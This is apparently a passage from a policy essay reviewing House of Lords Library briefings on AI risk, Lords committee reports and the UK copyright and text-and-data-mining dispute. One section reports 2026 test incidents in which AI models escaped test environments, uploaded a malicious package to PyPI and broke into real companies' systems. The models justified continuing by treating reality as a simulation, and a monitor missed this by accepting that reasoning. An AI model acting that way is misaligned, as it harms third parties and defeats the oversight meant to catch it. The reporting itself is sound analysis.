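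Lord Fairfax had asked what the government was doing about the risk, so it was reasonable for the Library to list what else could be done. The Library was also careful about the risk itself, calling the pathways to loss of control theoretical and reporting that experts disagree about when, "if ever", active loss of control will become a significant danger. Its treatment of the remedies is weaker because it leaves out what a ban or mandatory testing would cost and whether either could be enforced, which even a peer who takes the risk seriously needs to know. A paragraph from one informed critic would have been enough to fill this gap.

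That paragraph would have helped Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green peer who began "from a position of some scepticism" and told the committee that a growing number of experts doubt that large language models will ever reach human-level intelligence. The article would have given her little help. Other speakers had support from ControlAI as well as the Library. Lord Fairfax thanked the group for helping him prepare his speech, and Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick credited its briefings for her understanding that "no technical solution is in sight". Lord Hunt of Kings Heath also thanked the group three weeks later, when he opened a debate on an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (Hansard, 2026). The Library reports that over 100 parliamentarians support ControlAI but does not mention that the group helps parliamentarians with speeches.

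### The 2026 incidents

"Experts agree that AI systems are currently not capable of undermining human control," the Library wrote. For this it cited the January 2025 safety report and an October 2025 update to it, so the consensus comes from a single series of reports. The Library summarised these sources fairly, immediately adding the report's finding that some systems had begun to show "rudimentary versions" of the relevant capabilities.

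On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that included a fourth incident.

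All four happened in hacking exercises in which Claude had to find a secret on a target machine. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic had also switched off the usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

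Throughout, the model described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. When Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic attributed this to recklessness and "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. Another model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns.

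These incidents do not disprove the Library's sentence, because they were not active loss of control as the Library defines it. Anthropic found no sign that the models had hidden their actions, pursued goals of their own or tried to evade oversight, and nothing in its assessment suggests that staff could not have stopped them.

The break-ins are closer to the passive kind of loss of control, which the sentence does not cover. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and Anthropic discovered the break-ins later by searching old transcripts. One type of automated monitor that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 transcript missed the attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. The incidents also involved misaligned behaviour in the systems of real companies, whereas the Library's example uses an imaginary one.

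Anthropic was assessing its own models, and METR, an independent evaluation group, has agreed to investigate. There is other evidence that the misconfiguration was only part of the problem. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in a test that deliberately gave it internet access. OpenAI's case is even harder to reconcile with the January consensus, because its models escaped an environment meant to contain them.

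The fourth incident in Anthropic's assessment involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and happened in January 2026, the month of Lord Fairfax's debate. Anthropic did not find it until August, so neither the Library nor Lord Leong could have known about it at the time. In early December 2026, the Library's science and technology listing showed no briefing since June on loss of control or the incidents. The Library does not promise to update its briefings, and the January article still uses the present tense in "experts agree".

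## How do the briefings report Lords inquiries and the copyright dispute?

Lords committees give the Library some of its best material on AI. The House usually debates a committee's report only after the government has replied to it, often months later, on a take-note motion from the committee's chair. A briefing for the debate can therefore cover the report, the reply and later developments, which matter more the later the debate takes place.

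| Report | Published | Government reply | Lords debate | Wait for debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency* | 18 December 2020 | 22 February 2021 | 25 May 2022 | 17 months |
| *Proceed with Caution* | 1 December 2023 | 21 February 2024 | 19 April 2024 | Four and a half months |
| *Large language models and generative AI* | 2 February 2024 | 2 May 2024 | 21 November 2024 | Nine and a half months |

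The shortest of these waits was brief by the standards of the House. Hansard (2024) records Lord Lisvane, who chaired the weapons inquiry, thanking the business managers for "arranging an early debate".

### The first AI inquiry and its follow-up

Lord Clement-Jones chaired the Select Committee on AI, which published *AI in the UK: Ready, Willing and Able?* in April 2018. The committee proposed a code of five ethical principles, including that AI should be intelligible and fair and should never have autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. It did not want a general AI law at that stage, and thought existing regulators were best placed to deal with AI in their own sectors. The Conservative government took much the same approach in its 2023 white paper, but by then Lord Clement-Jones wanted to go further.

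The House had appointed the committee for a single inquiry, and it ceased to exist once it had reported, so it could not follow up on ministers' promises. The Liaison Committee did this in three evidence sessions in October 2020, joined by Lord Clement-Jones and four other former members of the original committee. It was the first follow-up of its kind, according to UK Parliament's *AI in the UK* (2020).

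The resulting report, *No Room for Complacency*, called for better coordination of AI policy and of the use of data by national and local government. According to UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020), the report also found that ministers had spent long enough deciding what ethical AI meant and should now work out how to put it into practice. The Lords committee wanted a cabinet committee to direct AI policy, and Andy Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI almost six years later, in November 2026.

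UK Parliament's *Government response to AI in the UK* (2021) dates the government's reply to 22 February 2021. The government gave a fuller answer that September, when it published a National AI Strategy. In the May 2022 debate, Lord Clement-Jones reminded peers that the original inquiry's report dated from April 2018 (Hansard, 2022).

The House of Lords briefing for the debate sensibly covered both reports, since the second is a check on the first. Its opening summary is less helpful because it leaves out the Liaison Committee's criticism of ministers. It quotes the government's view that AI could "rewrite the rules of entire industries" and its ambition to be an "AI superpower", but says only that the committee had examined how the government was implementing its AI policy.

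### AI in weapon systems

*Proceed with Caution* also came from a committee with a single inquiry, on autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human involvement. The committee concluded that human control must be "consistently embedded at all stages of a system's lifecycle" (quoted in Drone Wars' *Proceed in Harmony*, 2024). Having a person approve each strike would not be enough, because by then the designers have already settled much of what the weapon can recognise and how it will behave.

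The committee also recommended a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control, according to Computer Weekly. On procurement, it had heard that the Ministry of Defence was too bureaucratic, lacked accountability and was short of expertise in software and data. It wanted the UK to lead international efforts to regulate autonomous weapons, which the Bletchley summit a month earlier had not covered. It also asked ministers to adopt a working definition of these weapons, since countries will struggle to limit them if they define them differently. UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI* adds that the committee wanted Parliament to have a bigger role in decisions about autonomous weapons.

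The government replied on 21 February 2024, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Building a smarter smartbomb* (2024). It welcomed the analysis, but told the committee that its message of caution already "mirrors the MoD's approach to AI adoption". It declined to adopt a definition. Computer Weekly reported that the ministry's priority was to maximise military capability against adversaries who "are unlikely to be as responsible".

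This was a convenient way for the ministry to accept the report, because if it was already cautious, it had little to change. It could also agree about human control without ruling out any particular weapon. The committee's demands hardly seem radical enough to excuse the reply. Drone Wars, which campaigns against armed drones, called the committee's conclusions "hardly radical" and thought its members came from the core of the security establishment.

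In the April debate, some peers criticised the government for refusing to limit autonomous weapons, while others thought too much caution would hold back progress. It is unclear whether the Library published a briefing for the debate. One would have been useful, because a researcher could have used it to check, recommendation by recommendation, the ministry's claim that it was already doing everything recommended.

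### Large language models

The Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) two months after the weapons report. It thought that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, and that ministers should do more to take advantage of the technology and deal with near-term risks to security and society. Otherwise, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the UK would lose influence and come to depend on foreign companies for a critical technology.

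Part of this view has held up, as near-term security has deserved all the attention the committee wanted for it. But when AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026, the break-ins were both security incidents and failures of oversight. It is now harder to treat security and oversight as competing priorities for ministers.

The committee also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the interests of the companies they are supposed to oversee. The risk is greater when a few companies hold most of the expertise, because governments need those companies' advice on how to regulate them. The committee wanted ministers to decide whether copyright law protected creators well enough and, if there was serious doubt, to set out options for changing it.

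Baroness Stowell of Beeston, the committee's Conservative chair, criticised the Conservative government's reply. In a letter quoted in UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*, she called the government's work on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating" and accused it of "avoiding taking sides on a contentious topic", which she thought amounted to endorsing what technology companies were doing.

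Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote back on 16 May, before Labour won the July election. The Communications and Digital Committee is permanent, so it could continue its work after the election. UK Parliament's *Large language models* (2023) lists another letter from the chair to the technology department's top official in October. Baroness Stowell opened the debate on 21 November, recorded in Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). The written reply before the House was from the previous government, and Lord Vallance answered for the new one.

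The Library probably wrote a briefing for the debate, which would have been particularly valuable because peers needed to know which of the old government's commitments the new one had kept. OpenUK's *House of Lords, "Large language models and generative AI"* (2024) lists a House of Lords publication on the report dated 15 November 2024. That is nine months after the report itself came out and six days before the debate, which fits the Library's usual timing for a briefing.

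### Text and data mining

Less than four weeks after the debate, the Labour government took a side on copyright with a proposal on text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large bodies of material to find patterns. Developers use this to build generative AI. They collect books, articles, pictures and music, often with software that crawls the web, and make further copies as they clean the material and convert it into a form the model can process. Training then adjusts the model's numerical weights until they capture patterns in the data, though a model can sometimes memorise a passage or image and reproduce it.

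Copyright can matter when a developer copies a work, trains on it or releases a model that generates something close to it. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) sets out the law. In the UK, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining, but only for non-commercial research. The European Union also allows commercial mining unless the rights holder has expressly opted out. Japan and Singapore have broad exceptions that include commercial use, and American courts decide case by case whether a use is fair.

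The UK had been trying to settle the copyright question since 2021. In 2022 the Conservative government proposed a copyright exception for text and data mining for any purpose, then abandoned it. A working group tried to write a voluntary code instead, but could not agree on one.

Labour's consultation, which opened on 17 December 2024, offered four options:

- Option 0 was to leave the law alone.
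- Option 1 was to require a licence in all cases.
- Option 2 was a broad exception for text and data mining, including commercial use.
- Option 3 was an exception with an opt-out, and rules requiring developers to be more open about their training data.

The government preferred option 3, which would let developers train on any work they could lawfully access unless its owner had reserved the rights. This would reverse the usual position for creators, who get copyright without having to claim it. An opt-out is also hard to use, because a notice on a photographer's own website, for example, will not cover copies of her pictures on other sites.

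### The January 2025 briefing and the data bill

Lord Foster of Bath, a Liberal Democrat, put down a question for short debate on how this model would affect the creative industries, recorded in Hansard's *Creative Industries* (2025). The Library published its briefing on 27 January 2025, three days before the debate. The summary of the House of Lords Library's *Copyright and artificial intelligence* (2025) says that copyright holders would have to opt out, which was creators' main objection.

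It also states that developers "are subject to copyright law" when they train models on large datasets. That is true, but a developer can be subject to copyright law and still argue that its training does not infringe it. By June 2026 the House of Lords Library was more careful, and its briefing on human relationships described the application of copyright to training as "disputed". The government called the law uncertain, while people in the creative industries called the practice infringement.

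The January briefing was out of date within a day. On the Tuesday, peers debated and passed Baroness Kidron's amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which would have reinforced the application of copyright law to AI models and made developers disclose more about the works they used. In Thursday's debate, Lord Vallance acknowledged the strength of feeling behind the vote, according to Hansard. The Library could hardly have avoided this omission, but a peer relying on the briefing alone would have missed the most important development of the week.

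Over 400 people and organisations from the creative industries signed a letter supporting the amendments. They argued that creators cannot license their work to AI companies without knowing who is using it. A group of AI founders, investors and academics replied that the amendments were "a serious threat to the UK's potential to lead in AI" and that the consultation should be allowed to finish. Sir Chris Bryant, a minister in both departments concerned, told the Commons that he accepted the amendments' intention but that a bill about data was the wrong place for them.

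The Commons rejected the Lords' changes, and the bill went back and forth between the Houses. By 2 June, copyright was the only issue left. The minister opening the Lords debate in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) reminded peers that "the elected House" had once again overturned Baroness Kidron's amendment. The Lords gave way on 11 June, according to Harbottle & Lewis' *The UK's Data (Use and Access) Bill passes as Lords' concede*.

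Peers had wanted to put duties on AI developers, but the Act instead put duties on the secretary of state, none of which required companies to disclose anything. The secretary of state had to publish a progress statement in December 2025. By 19 March 2026, the secretary of state also had to publish an economic assessment of all four options and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development, including transparency, licensing, technical controls and enforcement.

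### The 2026 reports

The December statement reported that, of the roughly 10,000 people and organisations that answered the consultation through its online survey, 88% supported licensing in all cases and 3% supported the government's preferred option. These figures are good evidence of how strongly creators felt, but poor evidence of wider opinion. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that many responses repeated or built on template letters and survey answers. In June 2026 the Library accurately wrote that consultees had "largely rejected" the reforms, but it did not mention the templates.

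The Communications and Digital Committee published its own report on 6 March 2026, less than two weeks before the government's deadline. Its members included Lord Holmes, whose AI bill would have required informed consent for the use of training data. The committee wanted ministers to rule out a copyright exception with an opt-out, make transparency a legal duty and publish a final decision within 12 months. It also found that copyright does not stop an AI system from imitating an illustrator's style or a singer's voice without copying any particular work, and asked for new protection against this.

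The report emphasises that the creative industries contributed £124bn to the economy in 2023, while the AI sector contributed about £12bn in 2024. This comparison is one of its weaker arguments, because an industry's size does not show how much it would gain or lose from a change in the law. The £12bn also excludes the gains from using AI in other sectors, which the government expects to be the largest.

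The committee argued more convincingly that nobody had shown copyright to be the main obstacle to AI investment in the UK. It also had evidence that indecision was doing harm. Reema Selhi of the Design and Artists Copyright Society said that when she asked image-generation companies to buy licences, they told her they would wait for the outcome of the consultation. She speaks for one side, but her account is specific and plausible, since a company has little reason to pay for something the law may soon let it take for free. A few witnesses still preferred caution, including the academic Alina Trapova, who warned against "regulating for the sake of regulating".

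The government's report followed on 18 March. Ministers had told a Commons committee in September 2025 that they no longer had a preferred option, and the report confirmed that an exception with an opt-out was not their "preferred way forward". Creators had called this exception unworkable, and some in the AI sector disliked it because it would still have been stricter than the rules in competing countries. Ministers promised not to change copyright law until they were confident that reform would help both the economy and the public.

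They also acknowledged that the effects of any UK reform are uncertain because developers tend to train their models in countries with permissive laws. A new exception might not bring much training to Britain, and a stricter rule might not stop companies abroad from using British work. This is a reasonable argument for gathering more evidence about an exception, but a weaker one against transparency rules, which could apply to companies that sell their models in the UK wherever they trained them.

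When the government replied in May, Baroness Keeley, who now chairs the committee, welcomed its decision to drop its preferred option. But in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), she argued that the government's offer only to develop "best practice" on transparency would neither promote licensing nor make the law enforceable. She also wanted ministers to rule out a new exception for commercial research.

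The Library summarised the dispute a few weeks later in one paragraph of its June briefing. All four references in that paragraph are to the committee's report or the government's reply. The paragraph uses the committee's report to explain how text and data mining works and to show that the law is disputed. It leaves out the committee's conclusions, including that the opt-out should be ruled out for good, but gives the government's position two sentences and a list of four actions the government "is taking": a consultation on digital replicas (AI copies of a person's voice or appearance), a taskforce on labelling, a review of how creators can control their work online, and a working group for smaller creative organisations. The committee's report is in the briefing's reading list.

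Progress on those actions has been slow. In August the government responded to Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, a petition for compulsory disclosure of training data, by pointing to its review of creator control. On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the equivalent Commons committee, wrote to the minister for creative industries (House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She first asked which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright. She also asked when the consultation on digital replicas, due that summer, would start, and whether the labelling taskforce would still report in the autumn.
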